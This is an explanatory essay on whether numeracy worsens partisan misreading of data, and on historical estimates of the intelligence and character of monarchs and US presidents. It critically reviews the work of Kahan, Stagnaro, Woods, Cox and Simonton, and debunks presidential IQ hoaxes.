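### The skin cream and the gun ban

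Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. Some people read that the numbers came from a trial of a cream for skin rashes. Others read that they came from a comparison of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. This is one of the skin cream versions, with the numbers as Yu and Opfer (2024) give them in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*:

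| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
| **Did not use the cream** | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were more likely to get worse than people who didn't. Of the 298 users, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 (84%) of the 128 non-users. Someone who looked only at the raw counts could wrongly conclude that the cream works, because far more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more users than non-users got better (223 against 107). The second comparison is misleading because the two groups differ in size, and the first leaves out the non-users.

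In the gun version, the rows were cities with and without a ban, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen or risen. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Each person saw one of the four versions.

Participants also answered nine questions that measured numeracy, which means skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. Their average score was 3.7. Numeracy overlaps with what IQ tests measure but is narrower.

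Overall, 59% of people chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. With the skin cream label, people with low numeracy were usually wrong, and only 48% of those in the top half for numeracy were right. In roughly the top tenth, 75% were right with the skin cream label, but only 57% were right with the gun label.

Part of this fall may have been reasonable caution. Cities choose whether to ban guns, and some may do so because crime is already rising, so a careful reader might hesitate to draw a conclusion. But that can't explain why liberals and conservatives made opposite mistakes. Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more often people with seven correct numeracy answers got the gun problem right than people with three:

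| | Conservative Republicans | Liberal Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer suited their side | +21 points (±16) | +32 points (±20) |
| Right answer went against their side | +3 points (±16) | +11 points (±20) |

Numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer was one they would like, so the gap in accuracy between partisans who liked the right answer and those who didn't was 25 percentage points at low numeracy and 45 at high numeracy. The 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could be as small as 4. There was no such gap when the data were labelled as being about skin cream.

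Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that a person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, but can lose them friends and standing if their own side rejects it. Partisans may therefore accept the quick answer when it suits them and look harder when it doesn't. When they look harder, only the more numerate are likely to find the right answer. Less numerate partisans often got the problem wrong even when the right answer favoured their side, which fits this explanation. If they had simply been repeating their party's position, they would have got it right.

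### Attempts to repeat the result

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one independent team that had reproduced the result, in Australia, six papers that had reported failures and three that had reported mixed results. In one of the early failures, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people favoured their own side but did not find that more numerate people did so more. Kahan objected, in an email that Gelman (2018) published in *Dan Kahan tells this story*, that their sample differed from his in size and in how widely people varied in numeracy and ideology. Kahan and Peters also repeated the experiment and got their original result again.

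Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address this objection. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, more than twice as many as in the original study, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the sample was suitable. Participants saw the same numbers, presented as evidence on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

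People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer when it suited their side. A given increase in numeracy raised accuracy almost equally in both cases, by 11.1 points when the right answer suited their side and 11.0 points when it didn't. On gun control, the topic Kahan studied, the pattern was closer to the reverse of what he found. Partisan bias was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, though this difference was not statistically significant.

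Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, showed 3,050 Americans data on mask mandates and COVID-19 cases, and offered two-thirds of them a dollar for the right answer. Without the offer, the partisan gap was 4 points at low numeracy and 15 points at high numeracy, but this difference could have been due to chance. With the offer, there was almost no gap at low numeracy and a 9-point gap at high numeracy, a statistically significant difference. As in Kahan's result, the gap was larger at high numeracy, but the gaps were much smaller than his.

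The payment didn't make people more accurate. Perhaps most of them believed their wrong answers, or perhaps a dollar was too little for such a hard problem.

A more recent British study again found bias but no sign that numeracy increases it. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked people whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had raised or lowered support for Islamic extremism. The least authoritarian participants were right 70.5% of the time when support had fallen and 52.3% when it had risen. The most authoritarian were right 30.6% and 53.7% of the time. However, the main analysis included only 323 of the 974 participants, a small sample for detecting an effect of numeracy on bias. The authoritarian group's accuracy also differed by about 30 points between the two versions of the skin cream problem, which politics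 can hardly explain.

There is good evidence that partisanship biases how people read data, but not that numeracy makes this bias worse. Kahan's original finding that it does may have been partly luck, since its margin of error was wide. More numerate people usually read the data more accurately, including data they dislike, but this doesn't make them less partisan. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* likewise reports less error overall among more numerate people, but no difference in how strongly their attitudes biased their judgements.

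### Intelligence and myside bias

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West had reached a similar conclusion by other methods. They study myside bias, the tendency to evaluate and produce evidence in ways that favour one's own opinion. In one experiment, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to accept that Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. Students with high SAT scores showed this double standard about as strongly as students with lower scores. In a 2013 review with Maggie Toplak, Stanovich and West concluded that myside bias has very little relation to intelligence.

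Much of this research used university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and this may hide a weak relationship between ability and bias. Stagnaro and colleagues avoided this problem by using a national sample, and they also found that more able people were about as biased as the rest.

### Bias or different prior beliefs?

Someone who trusts welcome evidence more than unwelcome evidence isn't necessarily biased. People have beliefs based on what they knew before reading a study, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a result that surprises them.

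People who trust evidence for their own side more than evidence against it can be reasoning correctly. Suppose that half of all reports are reliable, and that reliable reports are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time. A reader who is 80% sure that gun bans reduce crime sees a report that they increase it. A reliable report would reach this conclusion with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. The reader should therefore put the chance that the report is reliable at 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5), or 34%. If the report had found that bans reduce crime, the chance would be 0.74/(0.74 + 0.5), or 60%. For a reader who is 80% sure that bans increase crime, the two figures are swapped.

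This defence doesn't fully apply to Kahan's problem, because the question was what the table showed, not whether gun bans work. But prior beliefs can also affect how carefully people check an answer. An accountant who gets an implausible total adds the figures again, and a good accountant is more likely to find the mistake. Numerate people could likewise recheck a surprising table and catch their own misreading, even without party loyalty.

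Some of the evidence supports this explanation. In Kahan's experiment, people with average numeracy and middle-of-the-road politics were 26 points more likely to get the gun problem right when the data showed crime rising than when they showed it falling, perhaps because many people expected a ban to fail. Yu and Opfer asked 1,000 Americans for their opinions before showing them the data. More numerate people were more biased towards what they already believed, but not towards their political side. Numeracy also increased bias towards prior beliefs in the skin cream problem, which wasn't political.

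Yu and Opfer hadn't planned this analysis. Oddly, more numerate people did worse in two of the four versions, including one about the skin cream. Prior beliefs also can't explain all of the partisan bias. When Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for them, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points.

A better experiment can separate bias from prior beliefs. Researchers ask a factual question and get each person's median guess, the number they think is as likely to be too high as too low. The person then gets a message that the true answer is higher or lower than this guess, and judges whether the message is true. Since both directions seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability in the calculation above is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for either message. The person should therefore trust both messages equally, so any tendency to trust the welcome one more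 is bias.

*Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020) applies this method to beliefs about one's own performance, and *The Fake News Effect* (2020) to political questions. In the political study, differences in how much people trusted pro-Republican and pro-Democratic messages accounted for 13% of the variation in their beliefs, while age, gender, race, education, income, religion and the politics of their state together accounted for 7%. Researchers could test whether able people are fairer by comparing this measure of bias with participants' IQ scores.

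### Willingness to change one's mind

An IQ test measures the ability to follow an argument, not the willingness to change one's mind because of it. Psychologists measure that willingness with questionnaires on "actively open-minded thinking", in which respondents say, for example, whether people should take account of evidence that goes against their beliefs. For past presidents, the nearest substitute is a rater's judgement of how many viewpoints they considered.

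The direct evidence does not suggest that this willingness predicts fair judgement much better than ability does. Stanovich and Toplak reported in 2023 that open-minded thinking scores predict good reasoning on many other problems but not the avoidance of myside bias. This may be partly because people who describe themselves as open-minded have the same blind spots as everyone else. Kahan and colleagues accept that a trait of this kind may protect people from partisan bias, but they think it is rare and distinct from numeracy.

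In a 2022 study that Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues have since re-examined, Guay and Johnston found no evidence that "epistemic needs", such as a desire for firm answers, increase politically motivated reasoning. They also found little difference between liberals and conservatives in how prone they were to it.

Making evidence easier to read may help more than either trait. Yu and Opfer found that showing the numbers as coloured lines instead of a table raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, whether or not the data suited people's politics. In Gustafsson and colleagues' first experiment, a written explanation of the calculation reduced bias only slightly. In their second, putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

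## Estimating the intelligence of monarchs and historical figures

Most people who have held great power died before anyone invented an intelligence test, so researchers have to study them through biographies. Some researchers grade people by the words biographers use about them, while others compare what a person could do as a child with what most children can do at the same age. In 1909 the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods proposed the name "historiometry" for this kind of statistical history.

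### Grading royals by adjectives

Woods had already spent years grading Europe's royal families. He published the results in a magazine in 1902 and 1903, then in a book, *Mental and Moral Heredity in Royalty* (1906). *An "American Galton"* (McCann and Fiorito, 2025) describes how he found 832 people in biographical dictionaries and other records, and gave each person separate grades from 1 to 10 for intellect and morality. He included every relative he could find anything about, because he thought earlier researchers had picked families that suited their theories.

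Range restriction is less of a problem with royal families than with elected leaders, because kings inherit the throne. Asdell (1948), in *The Relation Between Inbreeding and Intelligence*, reused Woods's grades and named some of the people at each end of the scale. Grade 10 included Frederick the Great of Prussia and Catherine the Great of Russia. Grade 1, for people with severe intellectual disabilities, included Charles II of Spain and two sons of Tsar Alexis of Russia, Ivan and Feodor. Feodor's grade looks like a mistake, since he was physically disabled but had learned Polish and Latin.

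According to Asdell, Woods's intellect grade measured intellectual worth or fitness for royal duty, and the top grade went to the people who were most intelligent *or* most successful as leaders. A clever king who lost a war could therefore get a lower grade than a less intelligent one who won. Any later finding based on these grades that intelligent monarchs were better leaders is partly true by definition.

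Woods thought the grades must be about right because they roughly formed a bell curve. Asdell removed errors and duplicates, then checked the grades of the remaining 690 people. A bell curve would put one or two of them in each of the extreme grades, but Woods had put 9 in the lowest and 14 in the highest. Asdell's explanation is that very bad and very successful rulers attract more notice than average ones. Even a perfect bell curve would be little evidence that the grades were right, because anyone can produce one by putting most people in the middle and a few at each end, even if the wrong people are at the ends.

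### Woods on morality and power

Woods was a eugenicist who believed that heredity explained nearly all differences in intellect. He was less sure about morality, because he admitted that badly behaved royals had often grown up in badly behaved courts and he couldn't separate inheritance from upbringing. He still attributed more than half of the moral differences to heredity. He also claimed that morally superior royals had tended to survive, and he saw the inheritance of mental and moral excellence as a reason to believe in human progress. The British statistician Udny Yule reviewed the book in 1906 and called Woods's view of the environment "extreme and untenable".

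The grades are poor evidence for these claims, because Woods knew whom he was grading. If he expected the Spanish royal family to be degenerate, he could easily have read an ambiguous life as further proof. His grades would then make relatives look more alike than they were.

Woods's idea of morality also differed from most people's today. In a review that McCann and Fiorito quote, the psychologist Edward Thorndike listed chastity next to kindness among the traits that Woods believed people inherit as units. A faithful husband who persecuted a religious minority might score well on such a scale. In 1911, the chemist Charles Browne made a related objection, arguing that nobody can measure fame exactly because different periods and professions value different qualities. The same is true of virtue, since a medieval chronicler and a Victorian biographer could praise a king for different things.

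In *The Influence of Monarchs* (1913), Woods rated the rulers of more than 300 reigns as able, incapable or in between. He separately rated whether the country had advanced or declined under each ruler in areas such as finances, trade, military strength and public order. The two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.65.

Woods concluded that able rulers caused good times. He pointed out that a country's fortunes often changed straight after a monarch died, and that countries did badly without a reigning monarch. Of 66 regencies and similar gaps, he marked 36 as periods of decline and only 18 as periods of progress. But a regency often begins because a king has died and left a child as heir, which is a dangerous time for a country whoever governs it.

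Woods also marked both the rulers and their countries himself, and had no fixed rule for turning historians' adjectives into a mark for the ruler. He gave James I of England the same top mark as Elizabeth I. Historians are more likely to call a king wise if his country prospered, so the two marks would tend to agree even if the king had made no difference.

### How a halo effect creates a correlation

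The halo effect is a particular danger when one person judges both intellect and morality. Thorndike (1920) measured the effect in eight raters who had judged aviation cadets on general ability as an officer and technical skill as a flyer. Flying is a specialised skill, so he expected the two ratings to correlate at no more than about 0.25, after allowing for how little the raters knew. They correlated at 0.67 on average, and at 0.91 for one rater. Thorndike concluded that a "halo of general merit" had spread from one rating to the other.

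A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that a share *s* of the variation in each rating comes from the rater's general impression of the person, and that what remains of the two ratings correlates at *ρ*. The ratings will then correlate at

*r* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*ρ*

Thorndike's figures, *r* = 0.67 and *ρ* = 0.25, give *s* = 0.56, so general impressions would account for more than half of the variation in the cadets' ratings. If the two qualities are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), the ratings still correlate at *s*.

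The halo effect can bias ratings of a monarch's intelligence and character at two stages. A biographer who admires a queen may describe her as both wise and good, and a grader who recognises her may then raise both ratings because he admires her too. Hiding her name from the grader removes his bias but not the biographer's.

Thorndike nevertheless thought that historians could learn from Woods's methods. He later used them, and in 1936 he published a paper on intellect and morality in rulers. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) lists both men's work as research in which the raters knew whom they were rating, so a halo effect could have inflated Thorndike's results too.

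### Simonton's 342 monarchs

In the 1980s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton extended Woods's grades for intellect and virtue to study 342 European monarchs. He included only royals who had taken the throne. The table shows how their rated intelligence correlated with four other measures, and how often the more intelligent of two randomly chosen monarchs would also score higher on each.

| Measure | Correlation with rated intelligence | More intelligent monarch also ahead |
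|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 0.67 | 73% |
| Eminence | 0.32 | 60% |
| Morality | 0.23 | 57% |
| Number of notable events in the reign | 0.13 | 54% |

The correlation with leadership is probably the least trustworthy of the four, because Woods's idea of intellect included success as a ruler. The number of notable events is the only measure that Simonton calls objective, and it has the weakest correlation, as we would expect if raters' opinions had inflated the other three correlations. But a count of events is a crude measure of a reign, because a foolish king can also cause many notable events.

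The correlation of 0.23 with morality bears most directly on whether more intelligent rulers are more moral. With 342 monarchs, it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a fairly small halo effect could explain it. By the formula above, if intelligence and morality were unrelated, general impressions would need to account for only 23% of the variation in each rating to produce the whole correlation.

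The halo can hardly have been as strong for the monarchs as it was for the cadets. If *s* had also been 0.56, a correlation of 0.23 would require *ρ* to be about −0.75, meaning that clever monarchs really were much worse people than dull ones. More likely, the raters could partly tell cleverness from goodness.

Some errors could have made the correlation between intellect and morality too low. Simonton found that monarchs with high grades for intellect tended to be those whom biographers described as intelligent, able, educated and shrewd. "Shrewd" can be a criticism, so a chronicler who hated a king might attribute the king's victories to cunning, which would raise his score for intellect while lowering his score for morality.

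The true correlation between intelligence and morality in these monarchs could therefore be lower or higher than 0.23. Even if 0.23 is exactly right, the correlation is too weak to help much in choosing between two heirs to a throne.

### Cox's comparison of childhood milestones

Catharine Cox estimated the intelligence of eminent people from what they did when they were young. Her book, *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses* (Cox, 1926), grew out of a doctoral dissertation she wrote in 1925 under the psychologist Lewis Terman (Simonton, 2020). Terman was following more than 1,500 children with high IQs to see how many would become eminent. Cox started with eminent people instead and asked how well they would have done on an intelligence test as children.

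Cox chose 301 people from the top of a list of eminent figures. Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, explains the rest of her procedure. She compiled a chronology of each person's early achievements, and several raters compared the ages at which these appeared with the ages at which they would be expected in the general population. This gave a mental age, which she turned into an IQ:

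IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

A child of 8 who could do what most children can do at 12 would have an IQ of 150.

This method depends less on whether a biographer liked the person. A boy who entered university at 14 did so whether or not he later became a tyrant. But biographers still choose which stories to include, and proud parents may exaggerate them. Opportunity also matters a great deal. The philosopher John Stuart Mill began Greek at the age of three, but his father was willing to teach him. An equally able child of farm labourers would have had no such chance, and probably nobody would have recorded what he did instead.

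### James Madison's four scores

Cox made separate estimates for childhood, up to about age 17, and for early adulthood, from then to age 26. For each period she gave a raw score and a corrected one. James Madison, the fourth president of the United States, therefore has four IQs:

| | Childhood | Early adulthood |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw score** | 120 | 135 |
| **Corrected score** | 150 | 160 |

Cox corrected her IQ estimates for thin records. If a biography has little about someone's childhood, the raters have few achievements to judge. A boy who could read Latin at six gets no credit if nobody wrote it down, so his score stays closer to the average of 100. Cox thought the group's true IQs were well above the raw estimates. She used several independent raters, which let her estimate how reliable the data were for each person and raise the scores to compensate.

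The simplest correction of this kind assumes that a poor record shrinks a person's distance from the average in proportion to its reliability, *R*:

Corrected score = 100 + (raw score − 100) / *R*

With a reliability of 0.4, a raw score of 120 becomes 150. (The formula is a simplification and the reliability is invented, but they show how a thin record can lead to a correction as large as Madison's.)

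Corrections this large can change the ranking. George Washington's childhood score rises only from 125 to 130, while Madison's rises from 120 to 150, so Madison overtakes him without any new evidence about either boy.

The correction also assumes that the missing parts of a childhood were as impressive as the recorded ones. This may be true for some people, but others may have thin records because they did nothing unusual as children. Simonton says the corrected scores may be too high.

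The records may also explain part of the difference between the two periods. For the eight future presidents in Cox's sample, the average raw score rises from 127.5 in childhood to 140.6 in early adulthood. The more likely reason seems to be that university and the start of a career leave more evidence than a childhood at home, though the future presidents may instead have pulled further ahead of other people their age.

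Uneven records make it hard to tell whether more intelligent people become more famous. In the whole sample, Cox's IQ estimates correlated at 0.25 with eminence, measured by how much space reference works gave each person. But more famous people have longer biographies, which contain more childhood achievements for raters to count. Fame could therefore raise a person's estimated IQ even if their real IQ was unrelated to their fame.

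### Why these ratios are not modern IQs

A modern IQ of 160 is four SDs above the mean. About one person in 30,000 would score that high if scores were exactly normally distributed. Cox's ratio IQs have no fixed SD, so we can't tell from a ratio IQ of 160 how rare the person was.

The ratio also stops making sense in adulthood, because performance on mental tests improves a lot between ages 8 and 12 but not much between 25 and 40. Madison's corrected score of 160 would give him a mental age of 40 when he was 25, which is almost meaningless as a description of test performance.

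Madison never took an IQ test, so there is no reliable way to convert his 160, a judgement based on his biography, into a test score like the 138 that Göring got in his cell at Nuremberg. Even so, Simonton used Cox's scores as the starting point for his IQ estimates of every American president up to George W. Bush.

### Cox's ratings of character

Cox and an assistant also rated the character of people in the sample and found that they stood out for persistence, activity, mental power and what Cox called strength of character. None of these qualities requires kindness or honesty, and persistence may make a conqueror more harmful. The sample also included only eminent people, and people who give up easily seldom become eminent.

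The ratings were not very consistent. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.53 on average, but at only 0.13 for the trait on which they agreed least. If two people who read about the same lives disagree that much, their ratings of that trait reveal almost nothing about the person. Raters can at least judge persistence from what someone did over many years, whereas honesty in private dealings may leave no record.

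### IQs for Hitler and Stalin

Cox and Woods at least explained where their numbers came from, but the IQs that circulate for Hitler and Stalin have no such basis. No known record for either man names a test, a date and an examiner, as the record of a real score would.

The well-known sets of historical scores can't be the source of IQ scores for Hitler or Stalin either. Cox chose her sample from a list that the psychologist James Cattell had published in 1903, when Hitler was a schoolboy and Stalin was an obscure revolutionary. Woods graded royalty, and Gilbert tested the prisoners at Nuremberg after Hitler had killed himself.

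An estimate of Hitler's intelligence from biographies would depend heavily on the method. He left school without finishing, and the art academy in Vienna rejected him twice, so a rater using Cox's method might put him not far above average. A rater using Woods's method, which counted success as a ruler, might have given him a very high grade in 1940 and a much lower one in 1945. Any rater who knew about the death camps would also find it hard to judge his intellect separately from his crimes.

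## The estimated IQs of American presidents

In the summer of 2001, a hoax email circulated with IQs for the twelve most recent American presidents, which it attributed to the Lovenstein Institute of Scranton, Pennsylvania. George W. Bush came last with 91, and Bill Clinton came first with 182. *The Guardian* and the comic strip *Doonesbury* fell for the story, which had begun as a joke on a website, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Lovenstein Institute IQ Report*. History News Network checked with the phone company in Scranton, which had no listing for the institute.

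The invented scores averaged 156 for the six Democrats and 115.5 for the six Republicans. *George W. Bush Low Intelligence Myth Debunked* (2001), from the Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics, points out that a gap of nearly three standard deviations between the two parties' presidents is hard to believe.

People later attributed an IQ of 156 to Donald Trump. Snopes traces the number to a 2015 web article, whose writer guessed it from the usual admission requirements of the Wharton School, where Trump had studied. Fewer than one person in 10,000 scores that high, so admission to one business school is very weak evidence for it. Full Fact's *No evidence Donald Trump scored 73 on an IQ test* addresses an opposite hoax, a fake report that someone had found his school test results in a closet. As of August 2022, Trump had released neither an IQ score nor his SAT results, according to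 Truth or Fiction.

Trump often mentions his own intelligence, and in September 2026 he made it part of an argument about AI policy. When leaders of AI companies called for a slower pace and better regulation, he replied that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

Most of the research on whether more intelligent presidents do a better job comes from Dean Keith Simonton, who also studied European monarchs. His 2006 paper gives IQ estimates for all 42 men who had been president by then.

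### How Simonton filled in the missing IQs

Simonton started with three incomplete sets of scores. The first was Cox's IQ estimates, which covered only eight presidents: Washington, John Adams, Jefferson, Madison, John Quincy Adams, Jackson, Lincoln and Grant. Cox gave each four estimates, two raw and two corrected.

The second set was Simonton's own measure of "Intellectual Brilliance", from 1986. His team copied descriptions of 39 presidents, from Washington to Reagan, out of biographical reference works and removed anything that identified the man. Other people then judged which of 300 adjectives fitted each profile. They agreed well enough on 110 adjectives, which Simonton sorted into 14 traits using factor analysis, a method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together. One of these traits, Intellectual Brilliance, includes "curious", "inventive" and "intelligent".

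The third set came from the psychologists Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer, who asked biographers and other experts to fill in a personality questionnaire about the president they knew best. Simonton took the scores for Openness to Experience, which run from 0 to 100 and were available for 32 presidents. Most presidents scored low, and the average was 35.

Where presidents had scores on more than one measure, the scores agreed fairly closely. Cox's four IQs correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with Intellectual Brilliance and at 0.74 to 0.92 with Openness. Simonton used these relationships to predict the missing scores, with a method called expectation-maximization. The method starts with provisional averages and correlations, and uses them to predict each missing score from the president's other scores. It then recalculates the averages and correlations from the completed table, and repeats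 both steps until the numbers stop changing.

This table shows some of the results. The scores in italics are ones that Simonton filled in. Intellectual Brilliance is in SDs from the presidents' average.

| President | Intellectual Brilliance | Openness | IQ, lowest to highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Q. Adams | 1.2 | 98 | 165 to 175 |
| Jefferson | 3.1 | 99 | 145 to 160 |
| Kennedy | 1.8 | 82 | *139 to 160* |
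| Clinton | *1.0* | 82 | *136 to 159* |
| Lincoln | 0.8 | 95 | 125 to 150 |
| Washington | 0.3 | 14 | 125 to 140 |
| Nixon | 0.4 | 14 | *119 to 143* |
| G. W. Bush | *−0.7* | 0 | *111 to 139* |
| Grant | −1.4 | 2 | 110 to 130 |
| Harding | −2.0 | 10 | *108 to 140* |

The paper lists 168 IQs, four for each president, and 136 of them are predictions of this kind, which add no information about the men. William Henry Harrison and Rutherford Hayes have identical IQs in all four columns because they had the same Intellectual Brilliance score and no other score to tell them apart.

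The method also assumes that the eight presidents with Cox scores are a fair guide to the other 34. Simonton ran a statistical test and found no sign that the missing scores followed a pattern. But a test based on eight cases could easily miss a pattern, and we should expect one because Cox included only presidents who were famous enough for her sample of geniuses.

### Bush's estimate and its single source

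George W. Bush took office long after Cox's study and after the work on Intellectual Brilliance, so his Openness score was the only information Simonton had about him. The same was true of Clinton and the elder Bush. For these three, the lowest of the four IQ estimates follows a simple formula, which can be worked out from the published table:

IQ = 111.1 + 0.30 × Openness

The elder Bush's Openness score of 18 gives an estimated IQ of 116.5, Clinton's score of 82 gives about 136, and the younger Bush's score of 0 gives 111.1.

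Openness can't go below 0, so the formula can't produce an IQ below 111, whatever the raters thought of a president. Simonton's estimate for Bush is therefore no evidence against the hoax figure of 91. Bush's admission test results and Harvard business degree are better evidence, and Simonton mentions them as signs that Bush's IQ was probably above 115.

Bush's Openness score is unreliable. None of his few biographers returned the questionnaire in time for the main analysis, so the psychologists Rubenzer and Faschingbauer read biographies and rated him themselves. One outside response arrived just before their book went to press. Rubenzer and Faschingbauer warned readers to treat his results with more caution than those of other presidents. If they had given him an Openness score of 35, the average for presidents, his lowest IQ estimate would have been about 122.

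Simonton defends Bush's low score with a separate measure called integrative complexity. Researchers remove identifying details from passages of a person's speeches, then rate how far the speaker recognises and combines different points of view. Before the attacks of September 2001, Bush scored below every elected president from McKinley to Carter. This supports the view that he rarely discussed issues from several sides in public. It is weaker evidence about his intelligence, because a politician may keep his speeches simple on purpose, and speechwriters draft many of them.

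A few presidents took real tests, and their scores don't fit the estimates well. According to the Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics, Kennedy scored 119 on an early and rather crude test, and Nixon scored 143. Yet Simonton's table puts Kennedy about 15 to 27 points ahead of Nixon, depending on the column. Two old scores from different tests are weak evidence, but they suggest that biographers' impressions of a cultured, curious man may not match his IQ score.

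Press reports made the estimates seem more certain than they were. The Wilson Quarterly's *Smart and Smarter* quoted only the highest of the four columns of estimates, in which Bush has an IQ of 138.5 and every president has at least 130. That column extends Cox's corrected scores, which may be too high, to the other presidents. Simonton found no significant difference in intelligence between Democratic and Republican presidents.

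### Did the more intelligent presidents do better?

Simonton compared the estimates with ratings of how well each president performed, which he combined from twelve surveys of historians. The historians agree closely, usually placing Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt near the top and Andrew Johnson and Harding near the bottom.

| Measure | Correlation with rated greatness | Higher scorer of a random pair also rated greater |
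|---|---|---|
| IQ (four estimates) | 0.31 to 0.35 | 60% to 61% |
| Openness | 0.34 | 61% |
| Intellectual Brilliance | 0.56 | 69% |

These correlations are very uncertain because there have been so few presidents. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation to a scale on which errors are roughly normal, *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = 0.34 and *n* = 42, *z* is 0.354 with a standard error of 0.160, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.040 to 0.668. This corresponds to a correlation between about 0.04 and 0.58, so intelligence could be almost irrelevant to how historians rate a president or one of the most important factors.

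Even this interval is too narrow for the IQ estimates, because it treats the 34 predicted IQs as measurements. Those predictions come entirely from Intellectual Brilliance and Openness, so most of the correlation between IQ and greatness reflects how these two traits correlate with greatness. A fairer method would fill in the missing IQs many times, adding random errors of a realistic size, and check how much the correlation varied.

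Intellectual Brilliance has a clearer link with greatness, but it isn't the same as intelligence. In Simonton's 2018 account, "wide interests" and "artistic" are most closely tied to the trait, at 0.85 and 0.84, while "intelligent" is in the middle at 0.64. The trait also includes "wise" and "idealistic", which partly praise a man's judgement and values. A halo effect among the biographers could also make admired presidents look more brilliant.

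Simonton used Bush's Brilliance score to predict that historians would eventually rank him 26th out of 42. The calculation multiplies his filled-in score of −0.7 by 0.56, the correlation between Brilliance and presidents' ratings, which puts him 0.39 SD below the average president. With a correlation of that size, actual ratings spread around the predictions with an SD of 0.83, so Bush could have ended up anywhere from last to about fifth without contradicting the prediction.

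Events explain much more of the variation in presidents' greatness ratings than intellect does. Simonton's *Personal and Situational Factors Predicting Greatness Ratings of US Presidents* gives the weights of six predictors that together account for 77% of that variation. Each weight is the change in rated greatness, in standard deviations (SDs), for each one-SD increase in that predictor, with the others held constant.

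| Predictor | Weight in the 2006 analysis |
|---|---|
| Years in office | 0.55 |
| Scandal in the administration | −0.35 |
| Intellectual Brilliance | 0.29 |
| Years of war while in office | 0.24 |
| Assassination | 0.24 |
| War hero before taking office | 0.18 |

When Simonton replaced Intellectual Brilliance with any of the IQ estimates, its weight fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant.

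Being assassinated doesn't make anyone a better president, so its place on the list suggests that historians are partly judging how dramatic a presidency was. In a 1986 experiment, Simonton gave students made-up profiles of leaders, and their judgements correlated at 0.84 with the historians' ratings. The students gave the six kinds of fact about the same importance as the historians seemed to, apparently because they saw presidents with long terms and wars as strong and active. Historians know far more than the students did, but may share some of their ideas about what a great leader looks like.

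### Great presidents and honest ones

A 1997 survey asked 719 experts to rate presidents' character and integrity as well as their achievements, and Simonton reports that the character ratings didn't correlate very highly with the others. He considers Woodrow Wilson a great president but not a great person, and Jimmy Carter the reverse. He also takes the weak correlation as evidence that the ratings don't just reflect a halo effect, because experts who simply liked or disliked a president would have rated him high or low on everything.

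A president's rating isn't completely separate from his character, since scandals lower it. In a 2009 poll by the television network C-SPAN, 64 historians scored presidents on ten qualities, including overall performance and moral authority. The lowest correlation between any two of the ten was 0.46, so historians who think a president did well also tend to credit him with moral authority. But "moral authority" may refer more to his standing with the public than to whether he told the truth.

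Personality research on the same presidents suggests that some traits improve a president's reputation but worsen his conduct. *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) found that dominant, self-important presidents tended to get higher greatness ratings, but also behaved less ethically and faced more impeachment resolutions in Congress. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) found that boldness was associated with better ratings, and this mostly held after adjusting for Intellectual Brilliance. Impulsive, antisocial traits were associated with tolerating unethical behaviour by subordinates and with signs of bad character, but were almost unrelated to historians' ratings of performance.

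Rubenzer's project found nine qualities that predicted presidential success, and *New Study* (Rubenzer, 2004) indicates that one of them was *low* straightforwardness. Rated intelligence was another, although Andrew Jackson and Harry Truman did well as presidents despite low intelligence ratings. The researchers rated Clinton high on intelligence but low on character and integrity, according to the Minnesota Daily.

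The one finding in favour of a link between intellect and ethics comes from Ones, Rubenzer and Faschingbauer, who reported in 2004 that presidents who were more open to experience also scored higher on "ethics on the job". But openness is a different trait from intelligence, and the two usually correlate much less in the general population than Simonton's measures of them do among presidents.

The ratings also weren't independent. Watts and colleagues explain that the experts rated each president's personality and his unethical behaviour in the same 596-item questionnaire. An expert who admired a president could easily have called him both open-minded and honest. The researchers tried to limit such problems by asking about each president's personality in the five years before he took office, but a biographer of Nixon can't forget Watergate while answering questions about the 1960s. Each president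 was also rated by only 4.2 experts on average, so one enthusiastic biographer could noticeably change his scores.

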